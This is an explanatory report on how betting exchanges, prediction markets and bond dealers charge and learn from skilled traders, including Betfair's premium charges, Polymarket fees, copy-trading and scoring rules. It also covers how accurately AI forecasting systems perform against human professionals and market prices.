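Betfair chose to charge its most successful customers more instead of slowing them down. *Betfair faces criticism for massive rise in charges* (Cobb, 2008) reported that a Premium Charge introduced in September 2008 raised what they paid from about 5% to 20%. Betfair said that fewer than 0.5% of its customers would pay the charge, and that more than 98% of winning customers would not have paid it over the previous year.

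Most winners escaped because of the way commission works. Betfair charges commission on a customer's net winnings in each market and gives nothing back for losing markets. Two customers who each make £20,000 before commission, and who both pay a 5% rate, can therefore pay different amounts of commission.

| Customer | Won in good markets | Lost in bad markets | Commission | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
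| Wins and loses often | £100,000 | £80,000 | £5,000 | 25% |
| Rarely loses | £25,000 | £5,000 | £1,250 | 6.25% |

The first customer already pays Betfair a quarter of the profit. The second pays much less, and the charge was meant for customers like this. An AI agent that forecast accurately, or traded in and out of markets for small reliable gains, would resemble the second customer.

In July 2011 Betfair raised the charge to as much as 60% for some customers. The increase applied to those with a lifetime net profit of more than £250,000 from over 1,000 markets whose commission was less than 40% of gross profit, according to a press report that Librettist copied to a racing forum in *Betfair issue lengthy suicide note*. Betfair expected this to affect 0.1% of its 3.8 million registered users. A spokesman said these customers paid too little for the benefit they got from Betfair's "ecosystem".

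Betfair also justified the charge by the cost of attracting customers for the winners to bet against. A forum user in the thread *Betfair Premium Charges* posted what appears to be a reply from Betfair's customer service. According to the reply, Betfair spends heavily on marketing to attract and keep customers, and fewer than 2% of winners withdraw money while paying Betfair less than it cost to bring that money in. This is the problem in the recycling calculation. Opponents replied that the charge punished skill, and that a customer who loses for a year and then wins gets no help with the earlier losses.

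Rival exchanges hoped to attract the customers who objected. But Betfair said in 2012 that most of those affected by the 2011 increase had continued to bet, and that the effect on how much other customers could bet was limited. Betfair had a reason to reassure its shareholders, but the claim is plausible. A winner who moved to a smaller exchange would pay less but find fewer people to bet against, so keeping 40% of a large profit on Betfair could be worth more than keeping 95% of a small one elsewhere.

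In January 2025 Betfair replaced the Premium Charge with an Expert Fee, which depends on gross profit over the last 52 weeks instead of over the customer's lifetime. Racing Post's *Betfair to introduce new commission system for 2025 as premium charge is dropped* (2024) gives the terms.

| Gross profit over 52 weeks | Rate |
|---|---|
| Less than £25,000 | No extra fee |
| £25,000–£100,000 | 20% |
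| More than £100,000 | 40% |

Betfair said that 80% of those paying the old charge would pay less, and half would pay no additional fee. It called the change the first of several improvements meant to build liquidity, the amount of money available to bet against. Betting on British races on the exchange had fallen every year since 2016. This decline suggests that an exchange short of people to bet against has less power to charge the ones it has. It is not good evidence that the Premium Charge drove winners away, since Racing Post notes that some customers who offered odds had left to avoid disclosing their finances for affordability checks.

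### Polymarket's taker fee

Polymarket charged no trading fees until 7 January 2026. It then introduced a taker fee on short contracts about whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise or fall, such as those that settle after 15 minutes, and on some sports contracts. The exchange gives part of the fee to makers, which compensates them for losses when somebody accepts an outdated offer.

The fee is largest when the odds are near 50%. A small movement in bitcoin's price changes a short-term contract's true value the most at those odds, so an outdated offer is most likely to be worth taking. Suppose bitcoin jumps on another exchange and a contract on sale for 51 cents is now worth 53. A bot that buys it gains 2 cents before fees. A 1-cent fee would halve that profit, and a fee above 2 cents would turn it into a loss. A forecaster who buys at 51 cents because she thinks the contract is worth 65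 expects to gain 14 cents, so either fee would matter much less to her.

Armani (2026) examined these markets for the blockchain data company Dune in *Faster, Shorter, More Automated*. Polymarket collected $23.7 million in fees in the first 83 days and returned 20–25% of it to makers. In the five-minute contracts that Polymarket launched in February, fees averaged at most about 0.4 cents per $1 contract, of which makers got about 0.1 cents. That is small compared with a 2-cent loss on an outdated offer, but makers also receive it on harmless trades.

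Between mid-February and mid-March, after the fee began, automated accounts still made 62% of the volume in 15-minute markets and 55% in five-minute ones, while casual and regular traders made only 4–5%. In markets lasting four hours or more, automated accounts made 31%. Armani classified traders by how often and at what hours they traded, so some busy humans may be counted as bots. The study has no comparable figures from before January, so it cannot show whether the fee reduced the bots' share.

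Armani argues that the fee attracts makers, who narrow the spread and so attract more trading, but provides no data on spreads. Trading in these markets grew after the fee, but Polymarket also introduced the five-minute contracts at that time. In late March Polymarket extended the fee to more markets, including those on Spanish football and the number of Elon Musk's tweets.

A fee on trades is easier to administer than a charge on winners, because a customer cannot avoid it by opening a second account. But losing customers pay it too, and may run out of money sooner. Betfair avoids this by charging winners only once they have made a profit, but Polymarket's winners could escape such a charge by splitting their profits between wallets.

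### Returns by trading frequency on Kalshi

In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) used Kalshi account data to study trading in its American election markets between 4 October and 5 November 2024. They grouped customers by number of trades and measured each group's profit after fees as a share of the total it traded.

| Trades per account | Share of users | Share of volume | Return |
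|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

The accounts with more than 5,000 trades earned little per dollar traded, as market makers do, but traded large volumes. Among traders with more than 100 trades, those who held positions on both sides of a contract accounted for four-fifths of the volume. Polymarket is similarly concentrated, with 1% of its 3.1 million wallets accounting for 79.2% of trading, according to *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari, 2026).

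The 55.9% loss among customers who traded once is weaker evidence of poor judgement than it seems, because most of it reflects one election result. Of the money they put into the main presidential markets, 73% went on Kamala Harris, whose contracts cost about 40 cents for most of the month. Someone who put $73 on Harris at 40 cents and $27 on Donald Trump at 60 cents would have lost about 55% when Trump won, but would have gained over 80% if Harris had won. The other groups' returns also depend partly on how they divided their money between the candidates, so a single election cannot show how much each group would normally lose.

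The heavy traders helped make prices accurate. Crane and Strumpf compared forecasts by their Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, averaged over the last month of the presidential race. Lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Kalshi, Polymarket, Betfair and British bookmakers | 0.166–0.185 |
| PredictIt, which capped each trader at $850 per contract | 0.219 |
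| Three models based on polls | 0.241–0.252 |

PredictIt caps every trader's stake. In 2016, registered Democrats there placed 36% of their shares on Trump, and registered Republicans placed 58%. On Kalshi in 2024, the politics of heavy traders' home areas had no relation to the side they took. Crane and Strumpf conclude that a cap keeps profit-seeking traders from outweighing those who back their own party. Their comparison is consistent with this, but it rests on one race, and PredictIt also charged high fees.

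Markets with little money were less accurate. Kalshi's contracts on 24 seats in the House of Representatives had a worse Brier score than FiveThirtyEight's poll-based model. A trader who followed the model would have made 58 cents per dollar staked. But those markets drew only $236,000 in total over six days, so a better predictor could not have earned much there.

### Do losing customers leave?

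The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) attributes most of the profits on prediction markets to professionals, and argues that ordinary users often lose more than they would in traditional gambling. Yet the two largest prediction markets still handled billions of dollars in trades each month in 2026. In the earlier model of market makers, a market closes when its uninformed customers stop tolerating the cost. There are several possible explanations for why that has not happened here.

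Some customers may not mind losing, because they bet mainly for entertainment. Someone who loses $20 betting on an election she enjoyed following has spent about as much as she would on a cinema ticket and popcorn, and may see no reason to stop.

Others may not realise that they are losing to anyone in particular. A customer who loses an average of 5% on even-money bets still has nearly a one-in-three chance of being ahead after 50 of them. She would need about 1,600 bets before her losses were clearly more than bad luck, by the test that a bookmaker might apply to a winner. Most customers never place that many. On Kalshi, 70% of those who traded on the 2024 election made ten trades or fewer. The typical Polymarket user also loses too little to notice.

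New customers may also replace those who lose money and leave. Betfair's number of active customers fell by 10% in the year to April 2012, from 949,000 to 852,000. Almost the entire fall came from recruiting 96,000 fewer new customers than the year before, mainly because that year had included a football World Cup. An operator that relies on new customers can appear stable while losing many people every year. For example, if 10% of customers leave each month and the same number join, the total doesn't change. If recruitment then halves, the total falls by 36% within a year.

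The best evidence on whether individuals keep trading after losing money comes from Taiwan, where researchers had records of every trade on the stock market. *Learning, Fast or Slow* (Barber, Lee, Liu and Odean, 2020) studied day traders, who buy and sell the same shares within a day. Unprofitable traders were more likely to quit than profitable ones, but traders with a history of losses still produced 74% of day-trading volume, and 97% of day traders were likely to lose money in future. If people were day trading only to find out whether they were good at it, far more of the losers should have quit.

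Barber and colleagues attribute the continued trading to overconfidence and biased learning, in which people credit their gains to skill and blame their losses on bad luck. Their records cannot rule out that some traders simply enjoyed trading. Under either explanation, customers could know they were losing, and those who traded that much would have had many chances to notice. Small losses and constant recruitment probably account for most of the casual customers on prediction markets, but not for people who trade heavily and lose for years.

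Heavy losers matter most to a better predictor because they supply so much of the money. The Taiwanese evidence suggests they can keep trading for a long time, but it does not show how they would react if their losses doubled.

The bettors in New York complained that their odds changed after they had bet, which is easier to notice than an average loss. An AI agent that posted its offers early and let people choose whether to accept would give bettors less to complain about than one that bet in the last second, even if both won the same amount from them.

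## Learning from a better predictor, copying it or paying it

Counterparties that widen spreads, cut stakes, reject orders or add delays are trying to limit their losses to a better predictor. But its trades also reveal its forecast, and a counterparty that can use the forecast elsewhere may gain more by doing so than it loses on the trades.

### When a loss is worth taking

Suppose a bond is equally likely to be worth $99 or $101, and a client correctly predicts which 90% of the time. She sells ten bonds to a dealer at $100. Knowing her record, the dealer infers that the bonds are worth $99.20 on average, so it expects to lose $8 on the trade. Its rivals did not see the trade and still value the bond at $100.

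A hundred uninformed customers then arrive, half to buy and half to sell. The dealer offers bonds at just under $100, and no rival undercuts it, because each thinks it would lose money. All 50 buyers go to the dealer, which gains almost 80 cents on each, or about $40 in total. The 50 sellers go to its rivals, which bid more. Net of the $8 loss, the dealer is about $32 ahead.

If the client had sold 50 bonds, the dealer would have lost $40 to her and only broken even. In general, if her average advantage is *e* per bond, she trades *q* bonds, and the dealer gains *G* from later customers, its break-even half-spread is

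*s* = *e* − *G* ÷ *q*.

With *e* at 80 cents and *G* at $40, the half-spread is 40 cents on a trade of 100 bonds and zero on a trade of 50. On a trade of 40 it is minus 20 cents, so the dealer could pay her $100.20 per bond. A dealer with no later customers would have to charge the full 80 cents, and she would have no reason to trade.

A dealer with a zero spread breaks even at the same trade size however accurate the client is. If she were right only 60% of the time, the dealer would lose 20 cents on each bond it bought from her and gain 20 cents from each later buyer, so the limit would still be 50 bonds. A dealer with many uninformed customers can therefore afford to trade with an extremely accurate forecaster, as long as her trades are small compared with theirs and those customers keep coming.

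### Bond dealers that compete for informed clients

The example simplifies a model from *Information Chasing versus Adverse Selection* (Pinter, Wang and Zou, 2022). In the model, several dealers compete for the informed client's trade because whoever wins it learns what she knows. This competition, called *information chasing*, pushes her spread to zero, so the dealers make no profit on average and she keeps the $40.

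The other dealers know that one of them may have better information, and that the sellers who reach them may be the ones the better-informed dealer did not want. They protect themselves by bidding less and asking more. The uninformed customers bear the cost, which averages 40 cents each across 100 customers.

Information chasing requires a dealer to know who its client is and to keep the trade private. Most exchanges meet neither condition because they hide traders' identities and publish trades immediately. Pinter and colleagues cite a 2003 study of the Frankfurt Stock Exchange, where traders were not anonymous but everyone saw the trades immediately. Trades that were more likely to be informed got wider spreads there, as the ordinary theory predicts.

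Pinter and colleagues tested their model on British government bonds, or gilts, which investors trade privately with dealers. They used regulatory records from August 2011 to December 2017, which identify both sides of each trade and cover 21 main dealers and 576 clients. They classed 292 asset managers and hedge funds as sophisticated, and defined informed clients as the third of this group with the highest profit per pound traded. The other 284 clients, classed as unsophisticated, were mostly insurers, pension funds, government bodies and ordinary companies.

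Informed clients paid about 0.5 basis points less than unsophisticated ones, or £500 on a £10 million trade. The gap was the same size among clients who traded the same bond with the same dealer on the same day, and it remained after adjusting for client and trade size. The measure of skill is slightly circular, since a client who gets better prices automatically makes more profit. But identifying informed clients by how prices moved in the 20 days after their trades still gave a gap of at least 0.3 basis points.

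Dealers also seemed to use what they learned. In months when a dealer gave informed clients better prices, it did better trading with unsophisticated clients and other dealers. The gain grew over several days, so the dealers were probably learning about slow price movements.

The same informed clients paid higher trading costs in months when their trades predicted prices unusually well than in their other months. Pinter and colleagues' model explains both patterns. A dealer can recognise generally skilled clients from their records, but it can judge how much they know today only from the size of trade they request. If larger trades got better prices, clients would request them even on days when they knew little, and the dealer could learn nothing from trade size. The dealer therefore has to charge more for larger trades, and clients accept the higher charge only when their forecasts are strong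 enough to justify it.

| Comparison | Who gets the better price | Which force is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Two clients with different records | The better forecaster | Information chasing |
| One client on different occasions | The client when she knows less | Adverse selection |
| Traders on an anonymous exchange | Nobody, as all see the same quotes | Adverse selection |

Dealers may give informed clients better prices without trying to learn from them. *Price Discovery* (2010) describes euro–dollar spreads that ranged from about 4 pips on large trades by financial firms, which dealers considered the best informed, to 13 pips on small trades by importers and exporters. Such a gap could arise because a hedge fund can easily compare dealers' quotes, while a small importer may not try. Osler, Bjønnes and Kathitziotis (2016), in *Bid-Ask Spreads in OTC Markets*, argue that dealers in such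 markets set different prices according to clients' information, sophistication and trading volume. The gilt study is better evidence of learning because it links the discounts to dealers' later profits, although something else could have affected both.

Dealers sought information much more aggressively in a crisis. In September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts, gilt prices collapsed, and pension funds had to sell bonds to raise cash. *Dealers, Information, and Liquidity Crises in Safe Assets* (Czech and Monroe, 2025) compared trades in the same bond with the same dealer within 30 minutes of each other. At the height of the crisis, informed investors paid about 20 basis points less than others. Before the crisis, trading costs had averaged 3 basis points. Dealers that traded more with informed investors then charged uninformed ones about 10 basis points more and traded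 less with them. These dealers also used what they had learned to profit in the anonymous market between dealers. These effects reversed once the Bank of England began buying bonds.

An AI agent with a good record might therefore get better prices from a bond dealer than an ordinary client, at the expense of the dealer's other customers. It would also reveal its forecast to the dealer. Kondor and Pinter, in *Clients' Connections*, found signs that gilt dealers pass what they learn from informed clients to their subsidiaries.

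### Bookmakers that accept winners

Pinnacle and a few other bookmakers accept winning customers, cap the size of each bet, and move their odds in response. Suppose a bookmaker offers decimal odds of 1.95 on both teams in a game and caps bets at £1,000. A skilled customer knows that the home team has a 55% chance of winning and bets the maximum. The customer's expected profit is 0.55 × 1.95 − 1, or 7.25% of the stake, so the bookmaker loses £72.50 on average.

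The bookmaker does not know the 55% figure, but it can search for it by changing the odds. If it cuts the home odds to 1.86, the customer still expects to gain 2.3% and may bet again, costing the bookmaker another £23 on average. If it then cuts them to 1.77, the customer stops. The bookmaker has paid an average of about £95 over the two bets to find an accurate price. If five other skilled customers would each have bet £1,000 at 1.95, the change saves it an average of £362.50.

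Unlike the bond dealer, this bookmaker gains nothing from the forecast when ordinary customers bet equally on both sides. On £20,000 of such bets, it expects to make £500 at the old odds, because it expects to lose less on home bets than it makes on away bets. It expects the same profit with fair odds and the same margin. The forecast is valuable when other skilled customers are waiting to bet, or when ordinary customers favour the side with the more generous odds.

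A bookmaker that limits winners can still benefit from their forecasts without paying them, by copying Pinnacle's odds. This helps explain how such bookmakers coexist with those that accept winners. If every bookmaker refused skilled bettors, they would all lose a source of accurate odds and have to spend more on their own forecasts.

### Copying a winning wallet

Polymarket's trades are public, so anyone can try to learn from its winners, even without having traded with them. *Beyond Profit Rankings* tested whether this is profitable. It required a wallet to pass several tests within one subject, such as football or politics.

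| Test | Past 180 days | Past 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Settled events | At least 20 | At least 10 |
| Share of events won | At least 65% | At least 60% |
| Total profit | Above zero | Above zero |
| Gains divided by losses | At least 1.2 | At least 1.2 |

The study also excluded wallets that often bet on both sides of an event, as a market maker would, and wallets with no recent results. It followed 1,101 candidates. The odds of a profitable week were 2.63 times higher for wallets that had made money the week before.

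That overstates how well past profit identifies skill. Knowing whether a wallet had profited the week before lowered a forecast's Brier score, a measure of error, from 0.249 to 0.231. When the researchers left out wallets whose profit the previous week was exactly zero, the score fell only from 0.248 to 0.246. Many of the excluded wallets were probably inactive, and inactive wallets are easy to predict because they are likely to stay inactive.

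The researchers then built a system to copy the candidates' purchases within five minutes. It generally spent $1 on each, paid at most 5 cents more per contract than the original trader, and sold when that trader did. They ran a simulated version against real offers from 13 to 24 October 2026 and a real-money version from 19 October.

| | Simulated | Real money |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 283 | 20 |
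| Amount spent | $693 | $20 |
| Profit or loss | +$44 | −$3 |
| Median extra price per contract | 1 cent | 1 cent |

The simulated account made $56 on one bet on the cryptocurrency ether and would have lost $12 without it. The real account did not place that bet because the trade failed a data check. The two accounts lost almost the same amount on the 18 trades that both opened and closed, so the simulation seems to have estimated execution costs well.

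The real account lost $3, mostly on bets that went wrong. The typical purchase went through 112 seconds after the original, and the copier paid an average of 0.6 cents more per contract. The $20 bought roughly 36 contracts, so the worse prices accounted for about 20 cents of the loss. The experiment shows that copying is technically possible, but it gives little evidence about whether copying is profitable, because luck alone would typically move the total result of 20 such bets about $4 from its average.

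Copiers who trade larger amounts face a bigger price penalty. If 100 contracts are on offer at 51 cents and another 100 at 52, a trader who buys the first 100 leaves the copier only those at 52. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) calls the resulting difference in returns the "imitation penalty". Many meme coins, which are cryptocurrencies based on jokes, initially trade through a formula that raises the price with each purchase, so a copier always pays more than the wallet it follows. Only one of the methods the paper tested for choosing wallets gave copiers a positive average return. On Polymarket, other traders can post new offers at the old price, and in seven of the 20 real purchases the copier paid no more than the original trader.

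Some evidence suggests that large, fast copiers make money. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* examined Polymarket bets on major military events and found that suspected insiders bet first, and bots and well-funded wallets followed. The suspected insiders earned the highest returns, but the followers took most of the total profit. Gillison (2026), in *More than 150 Polymarket wallets may have traded on military secrets*, reported concerns that foreign adversaries could read the same signals. The order of the trades does not prove copying, because the followers may have been reacting to the same rumours as the first bettors. Copying an insider also differs from copying a forecaster, because a few large bets on one secret are easier to notice than hundreds of small advantages.

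### What copying does to the copied trader

Copiers cost a trader money if they push up the price while she is still buying. Suppose she thinks a contract is worth 65 cents and wants 10,000 of them at 51 cents, for an expected profit of $1,400. If copiers push the price to 54 cents after she buys half, the other half costs her an extra $150. Many successful traders are exposed to this. Among the candidates in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, 55.3% of observed actions added to an existing position and 11.5% opened a new one.

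Once she has finished buying, copiers help her by pushing the price towards her forecast. She can then sell early and use the money elsewhere instead of waiting for the event. This gives her a reason to mislead them. A trader with a good record could buy a contract she knows nothing about, wait for copiers to raise the price by 5 cents, and sell to them. A copier who follows records automatically cannot distinguish this from a real forecast until the trader's record gets worse.

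A forecaster who wants to avoid copiers can split her trades among new wallets, though this takes some extra work. If copying became fast enough to take most of her profit, she would have less reason to do the research, which could leave the copiers with nothing to copy. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of decentralised prediction markets, ask whether copying also makes prices less accurate by leading traders to follow one another. It could, if copiers magnify a popular trader's mistakes as much as her good forecasts.

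### Paying for forecasts with a scoring rule

Somebody who wants a forecast can also pay for it openly. The economist Robin Hanson designed a market in which a sponsor's automated program trades with anyone who disagrees with its price. His *logarithmic market scoring rule* sets how much each trader wins or loses. Rahman and colleagues note that if the first trader in a market makes a dollar, either the operator or another trader must lose it. Hanson's sponsor agrees to take that loss, up to a fixed limit.

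Take a contract that pays $1 if an event happens. The sponsor chooses a starting price, say 0.50, and an amount *b* that sets the scale of the payments. A trader who moves the price from *p*₀ to *p*₁ receives

- *b* ln(*p*₁ ÷ *p*₀) if the event happens;
- *b* ln((1 − *p*₁) ÷ (1 − *p*₀)) if it does not.

A negative amount is a loss, and ln is the natural logarithm. With *b* = $100, a trader who moves the price from 0.50 to 0.90 gains $58.78 if the event happens and loses $160.94 if it doesn't. To move the price, she buys about 219.72 contracts for a total of $160.94, with the price rising from 50 to 90 cents as she buys. If the event happens, the contracts pay out $219.72.

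If her 90% forecast is right, she expects to gain 0.9 × $58.78 − 0.1 × $160.94, or $36.81. She would expect to gain less if she stopped short of her true estimate or went past it.

| Price to which she moves the market | Average profit if the true chance is 90% |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | $33.14 |
| 0.90 | $36.81 |
| 0.95 | $34.74 |
| 0.99 | $22.36 |

The sponsor's loss is limited because each trader pays for the position of the one before. If a second trader moves the price from 0.90 to 0.95 and the event happens, the first trader receives $58.78 and the second $5.41. The total, $64.19, is what one trader would have received for moving the price from 0.50 to 0.95. The sponsor pays only for the total movement from the starting price, however many people trade, so the most it can lose is $100 × ln(1 ÷ 0.5), or $69.31. If the final price is further from the truth than the starting price, the sponsor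 makes money.

A badly chosen starting price increases the sponsor's potential loss. If the sponsor had started at 0.10 and the event happened, it could have lost up to $100 × ln 10, or $230.26.

### Who would sponsor a market

Commercial exchanges have mostly stopped taking this risk. Rahman and colleagues describe how Augur, an early blockchain prediction market, replaced automated bookmaking like Hanson's with *splitting*, which Polymarket also adopted. A trader pays $1 for one YES and one NO contract, which together always pay $1, and then tries to sell one of them. The operator cannot lose money this way, but the trader has to wait for a buyer.

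The natural sponsor is someone who would use the forecast to make a decision. Suppose a shop owner can place an order that will gain her $300 if a product sells and lose her $300 if it does not. If the chance of a sale is 50%, she gains nothing on average by ordering. Now suppose a forecaster will tell her that the chance is either 90% or 10%, with equal probability. She orders only if the forecast is 90%, which happens half the time and gains her $240 on average. The forecast is therefore worth $120 to her, and a market with *b* = $100 provides it for an average of $36.81.

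This works only if $36.81 covers the forecaster's costs. The table gives the smallest *b* that covers them for different research costs and for how far the forecaster expects to move the price.

| Cost of the research | Expected movement | *b* needed | Sponsor's greatest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.50 to 0.90 | $2,717 | $1,883 |
| $1,000 | 0.50 to 0.60 | $49,663 | $34,424 |
| $2 | 0.50 to 0.90 | $5.43 | $3.77 |
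| $2 | 0.50 to 0.60 | $99 | $69 |

A shop owner who cannot pay a human analyst $1,000 could afford an AI agent that spends $2 on computing. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has made this argument for AI forecasters, and he expects them to make markets useful with as little as $10 of trading.

One gap in the argument is that the payment goes to whoever moves the price first. If ten copies of the same model each spend $2 and reach the same answer, one earns the reward and nine lose $2 each, so some would stop taking part unless the sponsor raised *b*. Small markets are also cheap to distort. If the true chance was 50%, a rival who wanted to mislead the shop owner could move a *b* = $100 market from 0.50 to 0.90 at an average cost of $51.08. Another trader could earn the same amount on average by moving the price back, but only if someone noticed the change.

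Anyone can also see a public price for free, so if a hundred shops wanted the same forecast, each would prefer that another shop pay for it. Companies can avoid this problem by running markets privately, as Google and Hewlett-Packard did, but few internal markets have lasted.

### Hiring the predictor instead

The shop owner could ask an AI model for its forecast and its reasoning. She would keep the answer private and would not need a crowd of traders. She could pay a flat fee or use Hanson's formula, which would reward an honest estimate even without a market.

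A market is more useful when the sponsor doesn't know whom to ask. The Jerusalem Post describes a working paper which found that about 3% of Polymarket traders did most of the moving of prices towards the right answer. A sponsor who could identify these traders in advance might do better to hire them, but weekly profits persist only weakly, which shows how hard that is. A market doesn't require the sponsor to choose forecasters, because they put up their own money and lose it if they make the price less accurate.

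A dealer can get a forecast at the same cost by hiring the predictor or by trading with it. In the bond example, the forecast is worth $40 to a dealer with 100 later customers. The dealer can pay the client $40 for it directly or buy 50 bonds from her at a loss of $40. If she trades, she risks her own money, which is evidence that she believes her forecast. A direct payment may be worth more to her if she cannot trade much herself. For example, a customer whose bookmaker has cut her stakes to a few pounds earns almost nothing from a good forecast, while the bookmaker could use it on thousands of pounds of other people's bets.

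But a forecast loses value as more dealers get it. If two dealers knew the bonds were worth $99.20, each would undercut the other until they were selling at that price, and neither would profit from the later buyers. A predictor that sells its forecasts must therefore either charge one buyer for exclusive use or accept much less from each of several. An AI model that any dealer can consult for a few dollars is in the second position, and every dealer's prices would soon reflect its forecasts.

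## How well AI agents predict and trade today

The best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as professional human forecasters, and a few have been more accurate than prediction-market prices. But most AI agents in published trading experiments lost money or earned no more than the general movement of the market would explain.

### Tournaments against professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which AI bots and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. It combines the forecasts of the ten best bots, does the same for the professionals, and compares the two teams by a *head-to-head score*. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

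100 × ln(*b* ÷ *h*),

where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to the result that occurred. Zero means equal accuracy. If the professionals gave the result 60% and the bots gave it 49%, the bots score about −20.

Metaculus reported that the bots scored almost exactly that in spring 2025. It reported a gap of 1.25 points a year later, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a gap of 0.26 points.

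| Season | Bots' average score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least that much 93.5% of the time. The implied standard error is about 3.2 points, so either team could really be about six points better than the other. Even a six-point lead for the professionals would be less than a third of the 2025 gap.

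The typical bot is much weaker than the best ones. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

Bots have done well in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest of about fifty questions. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten reported that a bot from the start-up Preseen came third in spring 2026, behind two humans. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares these contests to exhibition matches. Luck matters a great deal in them, and Preseen's bot was in 40th place partway through the summer.

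Most leading bots combine a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with software that guides it through research. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimated in November that general models were only about six months behind these specialised systems. The research is fast and cheap. A system from the company FutureSearch took five minutes and $8 to estimate a 7% chance that the rate of colds in the US will halve by 2040, citing 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human expert gave 5–10%.

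De Neufville says an AI model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question. De Neufville also lists weaknesses, including overconfidence and trouble reading some web pages.

### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people who have excelled in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and half from data series such as share prices and economic statistics.

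In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several models. Tests for a difference in accuracy between each system and the superforecasters gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi AI and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results are too weak to establish a difference, but they don't show that the systems and superforecasters were equally accurate.

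Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which often require judgement about unusual events. Seventeen entries were ahead of the superforecasters on the data questions in preliminary results. But the superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for how hard each set of questions was. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

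Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that some market questions are easy to answer from databases, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. It also said that top systems might be copying market prices, citing the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions.

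### Why matching experts is not enough to beat the price

An AI agent can match superforecasters and still have no reason to bet, for example when both put an event at 70% and the market price does too. To make money, it has to find cases where the price is wrong. ForecastBench gives forecasters a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so readers can check how much the forecasts improve on that price.

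Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, made this check with 423,396 forecasts. ForecastBench takes a forecaster's Brier score on each market question, the squared error of the probability, and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the due date. A result below zero means that the forecaster beat the price. To produce its published index, the benchmark averages these differences, adds back the market's average Brier score to get *B*, and calculates

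index = 100 × (1 − √*B*).

A perfect forecaster scores 100 on the index, while always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25 and an index of about 50. Dominus calculated what someone would score by submitting the price given in the instructions.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
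| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's own test models would have done better by copying the market price than by adjusting it. In Dominus's main test, 442 of 527 forecasters were significantly less accurate than the price on the due date, and none was significantly more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The due-date price is ten days newer than the one in the instructions, but it is the right comparison for a trader, who has to pay the current price.

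Cassi and the superforecasters beat the price in separate tests, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two results do not need correction for multiple tests because other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand. This argument is weaker for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for its high rank on the same leaderboard. According to Dominus, the AI in a *Financial Times* test on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions only matched the market.

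### From a forecast to a profit

Trading costs and a limited supply of contracts at the best price can remove most of the profit from a correct forecast that differs from the market price. For example, an agent might estimate a 65% chance that a contract will pay $1 when the highest bid is 59 cents and the lowest offer is 61. Buying 1,000 contracts at the midpoint of 60 cents would give an expected profit of $50. But the agent has to pay 61 cents and perhaps a 1-cent fee, which leaves 3 cents per contract. If only 500 contracts are on sale at 61 cents and the next 500 cost 63, the agent expects to make 1 cent on each of the second 500, and $20 in total. If the true chance is 62%, the same purchases lose $10 on average.

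The agent also has to consider how long its money will be tied up. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks bets by expected return per month. A 50-cent contract worth 55 cents returns 10%, or 60% a month if it settles in five days. A 50-cent contract worth 75 cents returns 50%, but only 15% a month if it settles in 100 days.

The size of each bet matters as much as its direction. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, proved that one family of betting rules turns greater accuracy than the market into an expected profit, provided that trading costs are small enough. The simplest rule makes the number of contracts proportional to the difference between the forecast *p* and the price *q*. Let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A trader who buys 2(*p* − *q*) contracts then makes, before costs,

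2(*p* − *q*)(*y* − *q*) = [(*y* − *q*)² − (*y* − *p*)²] + (*p* − *q*)².

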